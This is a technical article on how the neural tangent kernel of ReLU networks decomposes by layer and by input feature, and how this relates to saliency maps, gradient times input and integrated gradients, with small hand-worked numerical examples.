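# The neural tangent kernel and gradient-based attribution in ReLU networks

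## Saliency, integrated gradients and the neural tangent kernel

A neural network's output depends on its input, such as the pixels of an image, and on its weights, which training adjusts. Saliency maps and integrated gradients, two common ways of explaining a prediction, use the output's derivatives with respect to the input to estimate which pixels or words mattered. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) uses the derivatives with respect to the weights to measure how much training the network on one input changes its output at another. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), backpropagation computes both kinds of derivative from the same intermediate signal, so studying the kernel may help us understand the explanations.

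### ReLU networks and their gates

A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. In a fully connected network, every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Take such a network with a single output and without biases, the constants that many networks add inside each unit. Its layers run from $l = 0$ to $l = L$. Layer $l$ multiplies its input $x_l$ by a weight matrix $W_l$ to give the pre-activation $h_l$, and the ReLU turns $h_l$ into the input of the next layer:

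$$h_l = W_l x_l, \qquad x_{l+1} = \max(h_l, 0), \qquad f(x) = h_L .$$

The network's input is $x = x_0$. The last layer has no ReLU, and its single pre-activation is the output $f(x)$. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of one class.

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) treats each ReLU as a gate, which is on when the pre-activation is positive and lets it through, and off when the pre-activation is negative. The state of a gate depends on the input as well as on the weights. Let $D_l(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate in layer $l$ and a 0 for every closed one. Then

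$$f(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_0(x)\, W_0\, x .$$

With the gates held fixed, this is a product of matrices, so $f$ is linear. All the nonlinearity comes from gates that switch as the input changes. The activation pattern is the list of all gate states, and *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that share one pattern. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains that these regions are convex polytopes. Because the network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive constant $c$ multiplies every pre-activation by $c$ and flips no gate. Each region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin, and $f(cx) = c f(x)$.

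A network with two hidden units is enough to see most of this at work. Give it an input with two features, $x = (a, b)$, and let

$$f(a, b) = \max(a, 0) - \max(a - b, 0).$$

For positive $a$, this is the smaller of $a$ and $b$. At the input $(1, 3)$ the pre-activations are 1 and −2, so the first gate is on, the second is off, and $f$ equals $a$ near this input. At $(3, 1)$ both gates are on and $f$ equals $b$.

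The backpropagated signal $\delta_l(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the pre-activation $h_l$. It starts at the output with $\delta_L = 1$ and travels backwards through the same weights and gates:

$$\delta_l = D_l\, W_{l+1}^\top\, \delta_{l+1} .$$

A closed gate blocks it. In the two-unit network, $\delta_0$ is $(1, 0)$ at the first input and $(1, -1)$ at the second. (Where a pre-activation is exactly zero the derivative does not exist; the usual convention puts zero there, and such inputs fill no volume.)

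### Explanations from the input gradient

Feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it mattered to a prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores would fit, because there is only one prediction to account for but as many unknown scores as features.

The simplest candidate is the input gradient. One last multiplication carries the backpropagated signal to the input:

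$$\nabla_x f(x) = W_0^\top\, \delta_0(x).$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the input gradient into the saliency map. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters, and they observed that the input gradient plays the role of those weights in a linear approximation of the network around one image. Their map takes the absolute value of each gradient entry and, for colour images, the largest value across the three channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass. They also used the maps to seed an object-finding procedure in a 2013 image recognition contest. Its localisation error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object positions. The maps evidently carry some information about where objects are, although a colour segmentation algorithm also helped locate them.

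The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a ReLU network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was the sum of three features, the square of a fourth, and noise. The gradient for each of the first three features was close to one, whatever value the feature took. That is the correct slope, but it doesn't show how much the feature added in a particular case.

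Gradient times input repairs this by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the feature itself, $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, read the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In a bias-free ReLU network the estimate is exact, because $f$ is linear all the way from the input down to the origin:

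$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = f(x).$$

At $(1, 3)$, the two-unit network has input gradient $(1, 0)$, so gradient times input attributes the whole output of 1 to feature $a$ and none to $b$.

With $a$ held at 1, the network computes $1 - \max(1 - b, 0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $b$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against plain gradients. Raising $b$ from 0 produced the entire output, yet the gradient at the input is zero because the function has levelled off by then. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes that gradient times input has the same saturation problem.

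Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

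With $(1, 0)$ as the baseline for the input $(1, 3)$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is 1 over the first third of the line between them and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is one third and the difference in $b$ is 3, so $b$ receives a score of $\frac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$.

Two properties of the method matter most here. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the output,

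$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x'),$$

which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus applied along the line. Linearity means that if a network computes $c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the attributions for $f_1$ and $f_2$. In practice Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral by a sum over 20 to 300 points, usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise users to check completeness numerically and add points if it fails.

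Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that results of this type fix the class of methods in advance, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. In their example, the function is the minimum of two numbers, evaluated at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives everything to the first feature, while the averaging method gives each feature one half. They call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

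The baseline matters at least as much. Integrated gradients credits feature $a$ when the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and feature $b$ when it is $(1, 0)$. Both attributions satisfy completeness, but they answer different questions, which is why Koenen and Wright think attribution methods so often disagree. With a zero baseline and no biases, the line from baseline to input stays inside one cone and the gradient is constant along it, so integrated gradients is identical to gradient times input. Averaging the gradient makes a difference only when the line crosses from one linear region into another.

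### The neural tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as an inner product, $K(x, z) = \varphi(x) \cdot \varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ turns each input into a vector of features. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training labels. If $\varphi(x) = x$, this is ordinary linear regression. A nonlinear $\varphi$ allows the model to fit curved functions, while the fitting problem stays linear in the weights.

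The NTK falls out of a single small step of gradient descent. Suppose the network, with all its weights gathered in one vector $\theta$, trains on one example $z$ with loss $\ell$, a function of the output $f(z)$. The step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, \ell'(f(z))\, \nabla_\theta f(z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, the output at some other input $x$ moves by the inner product of this change with its own weight gradient:

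$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \ell'(f(z))\, \Theta(x, z), \qquad \Theta(x, z) = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(z).$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Its feature vector is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If $\Theta(x, z)$ is large and positive, a gradient step on the weights that raises the output at $z$ also raises it at $x$. If $\Theta(x, z)$ is zero, the step doesn't change the output at $x$ to first order.

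The two-unit network has six weights, so the kernel takes a minute by hand. Let $x = (1, 3)$ and $z = (3, 1)$.

| Weights | Gradient at $x$ | Gradient at $z$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the first unit | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 6 |
| Into the second unit | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) | 0 |
| Out of the two units | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 3 |

The total is $\Theta(x, z) = 9$. The output at $z is 1$. With a target of 2, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted rise in the output at $x$ after one step on $z$ is 0.09. The actual rise with the updated weights is 0.0918.

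Training on a whole dataset adds up such effects. With very small steps, and a total loss that sums over the training inputs $x_i$, the output at any $x$ follows

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, \ell_i'(f(x_i)).$$

This equation is exact for smooth networks and holds for ReLU networks as long as no gate is exactly at its switching point. However, $\Theta$ depends on the weights, so it changes when they change.

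### The kernel regime

In the kernel regime, the NTK stays nearly constant during training, so the network behaves like kernel regression. Jacot and colleagues found this regime in very wide networks. They initialize all weights as independent random numbers and divide each layer's sums by the square root of the width of the layer below. As the hidden layers grow, the random kernel of the untrained network converges to a fixed limit, which a layer-by-layer formula gives in closed form. Their second theorem is that the kernel also stays at this limit during training. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but the many small changes together still alter the output.

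The first theorem covers ReLU networks, but the second, as stated, requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because of its kink at zero. Jacot and colleagues remark in a footnote that the smoothness assumptions do not seem strictly necessary, but this is a conjecture.

With a constant kernel and squared error, training has an explicit end point. If the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs is invertible, the network converges to

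$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Theta(x, x_i),$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained network and the coefficients $\alpha_i$ make the prediction match every training label. This is kernel regression on whatever the random starting network got wrong.

This may not tell us much about networks in actual use. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the regime as "lazy" because a frozen kernel cannot capture feature learning, the process by which hidden units come to respond to useful patterns in the data. Very wide networks can also train outside this regime. If the output layer's sum is divided by the width instead of its square root, and the learning rate is changed to match, the network approaches a different limit in which units move far from their starting weights and specialise.

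### Two derivatives and two kinds of attribution

The neural tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights, while saliency and integrated gradients use gradients with respect to the input. Both kinds of gradient depend on the backpropagated signal $\delta_l$. The gradient with respect to the weight matrix $W_l$ is $\delta_l x_l^\top$, where $x_l$ is the layer's input, and the input gradient is $W_0^\top \delta_0$. If two inputs produce similar backpropagated signals, one might expect both a large kernel value and similar saliency maps.

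In the two-unit network, two inputs can be fairly similar under the kernel and still have saliency maps with nothing in common. The input gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 3)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(3, 1)$. The weight gradients at the same two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so training on one clearly changes the network's output at the other.

Another obstacle is that no formula can recover the kernel from input gradients alone. Doubling every weight in the first layer of that network and halving every weight in the second leaves the function unchanged. Saliency maps and integrated gradients depend only on the function, so they don't change either. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any attribution method. But the kernel value between the two inputs rises from 9 to 13.5. Any exact relation must therefore also involve the weights or the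 hidden layers.

The two objects also serve different kinds of attribution. When a network labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, feature attribution scores the pixels of that X-ray, while data attribution scores the training X-rays by how much they mattered to the prediction. The kernel is naturally suited to data attribution because, in the kernel regime, the formula for $f_\infty(x)$ has one term for each training example. These terms still need careful interpretation, since every coefficient $\alpha_i$ depends on the whole training set and deleting one example would change all the other coefficients. Outside the kernel regime, the kernel at a given moment in training measures only the effect of the next small step.

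A kernel value is a single number for a pair of inputs, with no breakdown by pixel, while a saliency map scores every pixel of an input without reference to the training set. Connecting them requires either breaking the kernel down by layer and by input feature or tracing how each training example changes the input gradient.

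## How the kernel splits by layer and by input feature

The neural tangent kernel of a fully connected ReLU network is a sum of one term per layer. Each weight gradient is the product of a layer input and a backpropagated signal, so each layer's term is the similarity between two examples' inputs to that layer multiplied by the similarity between their backpropagated signals. The first layer's term is also a sum, with one term per input feature.

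### One term per layer

The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W_l$ carries entry $j$ of the layer's input to pre-activation $i$. Raising this weight by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the pre-activation by $\epsilon\, x_{l,j}$, and the output then rises by $\delta_{l,i}$ times as much. The derivative is $\delta_{l,i}\, x_{l,j}$, so the gradient for the whole matrix is

$$\nabla_{W_l} f(x) = \delta_l(x)\, x_l^\top .$$

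Write $z_l$ for the input of layer $l$ when the network receives $z$ instead of $x$. The layer term $\Theta_l$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$\Theta_l(x,z) = \sum_{i,j} \delta_{l,i}(x)\, x_{l,j}\; \delta_{l,i}(z)\, z_{l,j} = (x_l \cdot z_l)\,\bigl(\delta_l(x)\cdot\delta_l(z)\bigr).$$

The double sum factors because $i$ occurs only in the signals and $j$ only in the layer inputs. The factor made of signals is the pre-activation tangent kernel (PTK),

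$$\mathcal{K}_l(x,z) = \delta_l(x)\cdot\delta_l(z).$$

The gradient with respect to all the weights is a long list of the gradients for the separate matrices, so its inner product is the sum of the layer terms:

$$\Theta(x,z) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} (x_l\cdot z_l)\,\mathcal{K}_l(x,z).$$

This identity holds for any width, for any weights, and throughout training, as long as no pre-activation is exactly zero.

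Several groups arrived at the formula for different purposes. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, used it to find the kernel's infinite-width limit for many architectures. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, described each layer term as the product of a forward kernel and a backward kernel, and used the two to explain why some layers align with the training labels more than others. The name "pre-activation tangent kernel" comes from Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, who proved the product formula for a single layer in an appendix.

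The forward factor $x_l \cdot z_l$ depends only on the weights below layer $l$. The backward factor depends on the weights both above and below, because the signal $\delta_l$ travels through the weights above layer $l$ and through gates whose states depend partly on the weights below. Lou and colleagues therefore call the backward kernel "essentially governed" by the later layers.

Lou and colleagues also identify the layer term as the NTK of the same network when only layer $l$ is trained and all the other layers are frozen.

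### A network with three hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the output weights are $(1,-1,2)$:

$$f(a,b) = \max(a,0) - \max(b,0) + 2\max(a-b,0).$$

At the input $x = (2,1)$, the pre-activations are 2, 1 and 1, so all three gates are on and the output is $2 - 1 + 2 = 3$. At $z = (1,2)$, they are 1, 2 and −1, so the third gate is off and the output is $1 - 2 = -1$. With a single hidden layer, the backpropagated signal $\delta_0$ is the list of output weights, with zero replacing each weight whose gate is off.

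| Quantity | At $x$ | At $z$ | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of the first layer | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Signal $\delta_0$ | (1, −1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) | 2 |
| Input of the last layer | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) | 4 |
| Signal $\delta_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first-layer term is $4 \times 2 = 8$ and the last-layer term is $4 \times 1 = 4$, so the kernel is $\Theta(x,z) = 12$.

The PTK is 2 because two units have gates that are on at both inputs, and each contributes its squared output weight, which is 1. The third unit has the largest output weight but contributes nothing because its gate is off at $z$. In the last hidden layer of any ReLU network with one output, the PTK is likewise the sum of the squared output weights over the units that are on at both inputs, so it can't be negative. In earlier layers, a unit still contributes only if its gate is on at both inputs, but its two signals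 may have opposite signs, so the PTK can be negative.

For one gradient step on $z$ with a target of 0, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the kernel predicts that the output at $x$ will rise by 0.12. Training only the first layer raises the output by 0.08, and training only the last layer raises it by 0.04. Both figures match the layer terms exactly, because the output is linear in any one weight matrix until a gate switches. Training both layers at once raises the output by 0.1196, which is 0.0004 less than predicted because a first-order calculation ignores the product of the two layers' changes.

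Large activations and large signals can increase a kernel value without making the gradients more alike, so it can help to separate length from direction. *MLPs at the EOC* (2025) does this for the activations when analysing how the layer terms behave in random networks. The cosine similarity of the two gradients in one layer is the cosine of the layer inputs times the cosine of the signals. For the first layer of the example, this is $0.80 \times 0.58 = 0.46$. Neither factor can exceed 1 in size, so two inputs have similar gradients in a layer only if both their activations and their signals are similar there.

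Classifiers usually have one output per class. Each output has its own backpropagated signals and therefore its own PTK, but all the outputs share the same layer inputs. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) adds the kernels of all the classes and writes the total as a sum over layers, a split it credits to earlier work by Novak and colleagues. The product form still holds for this total, with the sum of the PTKs in place of the PTK of a single output.

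### One share per input feature

The input of the first layer is the network's own input, so its inner product is a sum over the input features:

$$\Theta_0(x,z) = \sum_j x_j z_j\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,z).$$

Feature $j$ contributes $x_j z_j\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,z)$ to the first-layer term. In the example, each of the two features contributes $2 \times 2 = 4$, for a total of 8.

The share of feature $j$ is also the kernel of the network when only the weights leaving feature $j$ are trained. If the gradient step on $z$ changes only the three weights leaving the first feature, the output at $x$ rises by 0.04, half as much as when the step changes the whole first layer.

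The PTK factor is the same for every feature $j$, because a signal belongs to a hidden unit and every feature feeds every hidden unit. The weights therefore determine the size and sign of the first-layer term, but not each feature's share of it. A feature that is zero in either input always contributes nothing. For the pair $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, each feature contributes half of the term in every fully connected network, trained or untrained, unless the PTK is zero, which makes the whole term zero.

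Later layers split by hidden unit instead of by input feature. In the example, the last-layer term of 4 is the sum of 2 from the first unit, 2 from the second and 0 from the third. Writing each hidden unit in terms of the inputs generally produces products such as $x_1 z_2$, which belong to no single feature. The feature-wise split therefore covers only part of the kernel, and the size of that part depends on the network and the pair of inputs.

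### Biases and the scaling of weights

A bias adds a constant to a pre-activation, so the derivative of the output with respect to the bias is the backpropagated signal itself. The biases of layer $l$ thus add $\mathcal{K}_l(x,z)$ to the kernel, one PTK per layer:

$$\Theta(x,z) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} (x_l\cdot z_l + 1)\,\mathcal{K}_l(x,z).$$

Adding biases is like giving each layer one more input whose value is always 1. If every unit in the example, including the output, has a bias that starts at zero, the hidden biases add 2 to the kernel and the output bias adds 1, raising it from 12 to 15. The part of the first-layer term that comes from biases does not belong to any input feature.

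The layer terms also depend on which parameters gradient descent adjusts. Yang follows Jacot and colleagues in training weights that the network then divides by the square root of the width of the layer below, so each weight term is divided by that width, while the bias terms are not. If the example network keeps the same effective weights but is trained this way, the first-layer term falls from 8 to 4, because there are two inputs, and the last-layer term falls from 4 to 4/3, because there are three hidden units. The function is the same, but the first layer now supplies three quarters of the kernel instead of two thirds. Lou and colleagues divide the term of a hidden layer of width $N$ by $N^2$, so that both factors are averages over units. Layer terms from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the scaling.

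### Convolutions

A convolutional layer applies the same small weight matrix to every patch of its input. Let $x_{(p)}$ be the patch at position $p$ and $\delta_{(p)}$ the backpropagated signal at that position, with the layer index left out. Every position adds to the gradient of the shared matrix,

$$\nabla_W f(x) = \sum_p \delta_{(p)}(x)\, x_{(p)}^\top ,$$

and the layer term becomes a sum over all pairs of positions:

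$$\sum_{p,q} \bigl(x_{(p)}\cdot z_{(q)}\bigr)\,\bigl(\delta_{(p)}(x)\cdot\delta_{(q)}(z)\bigr).$$

This is an instance of Yang's formula for any network that uses a weight matrix more than once, which sums one product for every pair of uses. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each step of a sequence, so the sum runs over pairs of time steps.

The three-unit network can serve as a small convolutional network. Let it read a strip of four pixels as two separate patches of two pixels each and add up its outputs for both. The strip $A = (2,1,1,2)$ contains the patches $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the strip $B = (1,2,2,1)$ contains the same patches in the opposite order. The first-layer term between $A$ and $B$ has four parts:

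| Patch of $A$ | Patch of $B$ | Patch product | PTK | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), left | (1, 2), left | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| (2, 1), left | (2, 1), right | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| (1, 2), right | (1, 2), left | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 2), right | (2, 1), right | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Of the total of 56, 40 comes from patches in different places. A fully connected first layer compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position, while shared weights let a pattern on the left of one image match the same pattern on the right of another.

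The simple rule for features also fails when weights are shared. The first pixel of $A$ is multiplied by the same filter weights as the first and third pixels of $B$, so it appears in two products. It contributes $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ with the first pixel of $B$ and $2 \times 2 \times 6 = 24$ with the third. The PTK factor now varies with the pair of positions, so the weights affect how the first-layer term divides among the pixels.

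Similar comparisons of patches appear in the infinite-width theory. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) obtains inner products of patches by taking the number of channels to infinity. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) gives the first efficient exact algorithm for the limiting convolutional kernel.

### Where the input gradient enters

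So far the input gradient has played no part. The PTK at the first layer stops at the pre-activations of the first hidden layer, and the input gradient $W_0^\top \delta_0$ is one matrix multiplication further down. The inner product of two input gradients is therefore

$$\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\nabla_x f(z) = \delta_0(x)^\top\, W_0 W_0^\top\, \delta_0(z).$$

The inner product of the input gradients at $x$ and $z$ is the PTK with the matrix $W_0 W_0^\top$ inserted between the two signals. The entries of this matrix are the inner products between the hidden units' weight vectors. The PTK multiplies each unit's signal at $x$ only by the same unit's signal at $z$, while the inner product of the input gradients also includes products between different units whose weight vectors are not orthogonal.

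The example makes the difference visible. The input gradient is $(3,-3)$ at $x$ and $(1,-1)$ at $z$, and their inner product is 6, while the PTK is 2. The matrix in between is

$$W_0 W_0^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two units, each paired with itself, contribute 2, the same as in the PTK. The other 4 comes from the third unit at $x$, whose weight vector $(1,-1)$ overlaps with those of the first two units at $z$. As a result, the two input gradients point in exactly the same direction, although the cosine similarity of the signals is 0.58.

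If the hidden units' weight vectors were perpendicular and equal in length, the inner product of the input gradients would be a fixed multiple of the PTK at all pairs of inputs. This is impossible when the first hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs. Here there are three units and two inputs, and three vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Different signals $\delta_0$ can therefore give the same input gradient. Adding any multiple of $(-1,1,1)$ to $\delta_0$ generally changes the PTK but does not change the input gradient.

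The identity also explains why rescaling the layers changes the kernel but not the input gradients. If the first-layer weights double and the output weights halve, the signals $\delta_0$ halve, so the PTK falls from 2 to 0.5 and the first-layer term from 8 to 2. The hidden activations double, which raises the last-layer term from 4 to 16, and the kernel goes from 12 to 18. $W_0 W_0^\top$ quadruples, which offsets the smaller signals and keeps the inner product of the input gradients at 6.

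The kernel relies on gradients with respect to pre-activations, which are inputs to the ReLUs, not to the network. Ordinary training never needs the gradient with respect to the network's own input, so backpropagation can stop before computing it. The claim in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) that "both NTK and gradient-based explanations rely on input gradients" is therefore too loose.

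Two other inputs to the same network show that the kernel can be zero when the inner product of the input gradients is not. At $(1,-1)$ the first and third gates are on, and at $(-1,1)$ only the second is. The two inputs have no active unit in common, so every layer term is zero and so is the kernel. Yet the input gradients are $(3,-2)$ and $(0,-1)$, with an inner product of 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.55. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the PTK was 1 but the input gradients were orthogonal.

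The signals and the first-layer weights also combine into an object that describes a whole dataset. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) multiplies the input gradient at each of $n$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ by its own transpose and takes the average. Beaglehole and colleagues factor it in the same way as above:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x^{(k)})\,\nabla_x f(x^{(k)})^\top = W_0^\top \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_0(x^{(k)})\,\delta_0(x^{(k)})^\top\Bigr) W_0 .$$

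The matrix in brackets contains the same signals as the PTK, but in a different arrangement. The PTK sums over hidden units and has one entry for each pair of inputs. The bracketed matrix averages over inputs and has one entry for each pair of hidden units. For the two inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the AGOP is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5\\ -5 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of the AGOP gives the average squared sensitivity of the output to each feature. The off-diagonal entries are negative because the output rises with one feature and falls with the other at both inputs. Unlike the kernel, the AGOP depends only on the function and the data.

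## What the split fixes, and does not fix, about an attribution

The first-layer weights and the gradients behind the kernel's first-layer term are enough to compute gradient times input. But the kernel contains only the inner products of those gradients, which don't determine an attribution, so two networks with the same kernel can have different saliency maps. Saliency maps don't determine the kernel either, since networks with different kernels can have the same map for every input.

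### The column identity

Let $w_j$ be column $j$ of $W_0$, which lists the weights leaving input feature $j$. The output's gradient with respect to this column is $x_j\,\delta_0(x)$, and entry $j$ of the input gradient is $w_j\cdot\delta_0(x)$. Multiplying that entry by $x_j$ gives

$$x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) = w_j\cdot\bigl(x_j\,\delta_0(x)\bigr) = w_j\cdot\nabla_{w_j}f(x).$$

The attribution of a feature is thus the inner product of the weights leaving it with the output's gradient in those weights. The feature's share of the first-layer term contains the same gradient, but pairs it with the gradient at a second input:

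$$\nabla_{w_j}f(x)\cdot\nabla_{w_j}f(z) = x_j z_j\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,z).$$

In the three-unit network of the previous section, the signal at $x=(2,1)$ is $(1,-1,2)$. The last column below pairs $x$ with itself.

| Feature | Weights leaving it | Gradient in those weights | Attribution | Share of $\Theta_0(x,x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | (1, 0, 1) | (2, −2, 4) | 6 | 24 |
| $b = 1$ | (0, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2) | −3 | 6 |

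The identity makes sense because a 10% increase in every weight that leaves a feature has the same effect as a 10% increase in the feature. Raising $a$ from 2 to 2.2 raises the output from 3 to 3.6, and this increase of 0.6 is a tenth of the attribution.

The identity only requires the first layer to be linear, so it also holds with biases and with any activation function. In a convolutional network, though, many pixels pass through the same filter weights, so the inner product gives their summed attribution. The attribution of a single pixel has to come from the input gradient.

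The kernel does put a ceiling on each attribution. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$\Bigl(x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\Bigr)^2 \le \|w_j\|^2\; x_j^2\,\mathcal{K}_0(x,x).$$

The last two factors together are the feature's share in the table. Both columns of weights have squared length 2, so the ceilings are about 6.9 for $a$ and 3.5 for $b$, while the attributions' actual sizes are 6 and 3. The sign of an attribution, and how close it comes to its ceiling, depend on the angle between the weights and their gradient. This angle does not appear in the kernel.

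### When one gradient replaces the integral

In a bias-free ReLU network, the gradient times input scores sum to the output, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores. At $x=(2,1)$, both methods give $(6,-3)$, which sums to the output of 3.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove a more general version of this equality in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If multiplying the input by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, then the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and averaging over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a factor of $1/k$. For example, a network with one hidden layer of squared ReLUs has $k=2$, so its integrated gradients are half of gradient times input.

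Two other methods reduce to the same formula. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the unit's inputs contributed. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each activation function with its average slope between a baseline and the actual input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a basic form of LRP equals gradient times input when all activations are ReLUs, and that DeepLIFT does too if, in addition, its baseline is zero and the network has no biases. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) therefore classifies this form of LRP as a gradient method, unlike LRP variants that treat positive and negative contributions differently. The column identity covers all four methods in a bias-free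 ReLU network, so their agreement there is not independent evidence that an attribution is right.

Most networks do have biases, and Hesse and colleagues measured how much that matters. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet (about 1.2 million training photos in 1,000 categories), each with and without biases. They compared gradient times input with a numerical approximation of integrated gradients from a zero baseline.

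| Network | Mean relative difference, with biases | Without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG-16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The small differences in the third column come from approximating the integral. The large differences in the second column show that the identity is useless as an approximation for these networks when they have biases. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, although Hesse and colleagues warn that the loss may not be this small for every network.

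### One kernel, many saliency maps

Change the output weights of the three-unit network from $(1,-1,2)$ to $(1,1,2)$. The hidden activations stay the same, and so does the last-layer term. The PTK adds up the squared output weights of the units that are on at both inputs, so it doesn't change either. The two networks have the same kernel for every pair of inputs. But the saliency at $x=(2,1)$ was $(3,-3)$ and is now

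$$1\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) + 2\,(1,-1) = (3,-1).$$

The attributions can differ even when the output at $x$ is the same, unlike in the example above, where it rises from 3 to 5. Output weights $(1,1,-2)$ and $(-1,1,2)$ both give an output of 1 at $x$, and the kernel is still the same. Gradient times input is $(-2,3)$ for the first network and $(2,-1)$ for the second, so each feature's contribution has opposite signs in the two networks.

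The signs of the three output weights can be chosen in eight ways. All eight give the same kernel, but each gives a different input gradient at $x$. In deeper networks, flipping the sign of one output weight generally changes the terms for earlier layers, because backpropagated signals from different units mix. Flipping the signs of all the output weights reverses every attribution but leaves the kernel unchanged at any depth, because every backpropagated signal changes sign and the product of any two stays the same.

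### One function, many kernels

Rescaling whole layers, as shown earlier, can change the kernel without changing the function or its attributions. The same is true of rescaling a single unit. Double the weights into the third hidden unit and halve the weight out of it, and the kernel of $x$ with itself changes:

| | Original network | After rescaling the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal $\delta_0(x)$ | (1, −1, 2) | (1, −1, 1) |
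| Hidden activations at $x$ | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
| First-layer term | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Last-layer term | 6 × 1 = 6 | 9 × 1 = 9 |
| $\Theta(x,x)$ | 36 | 24 |

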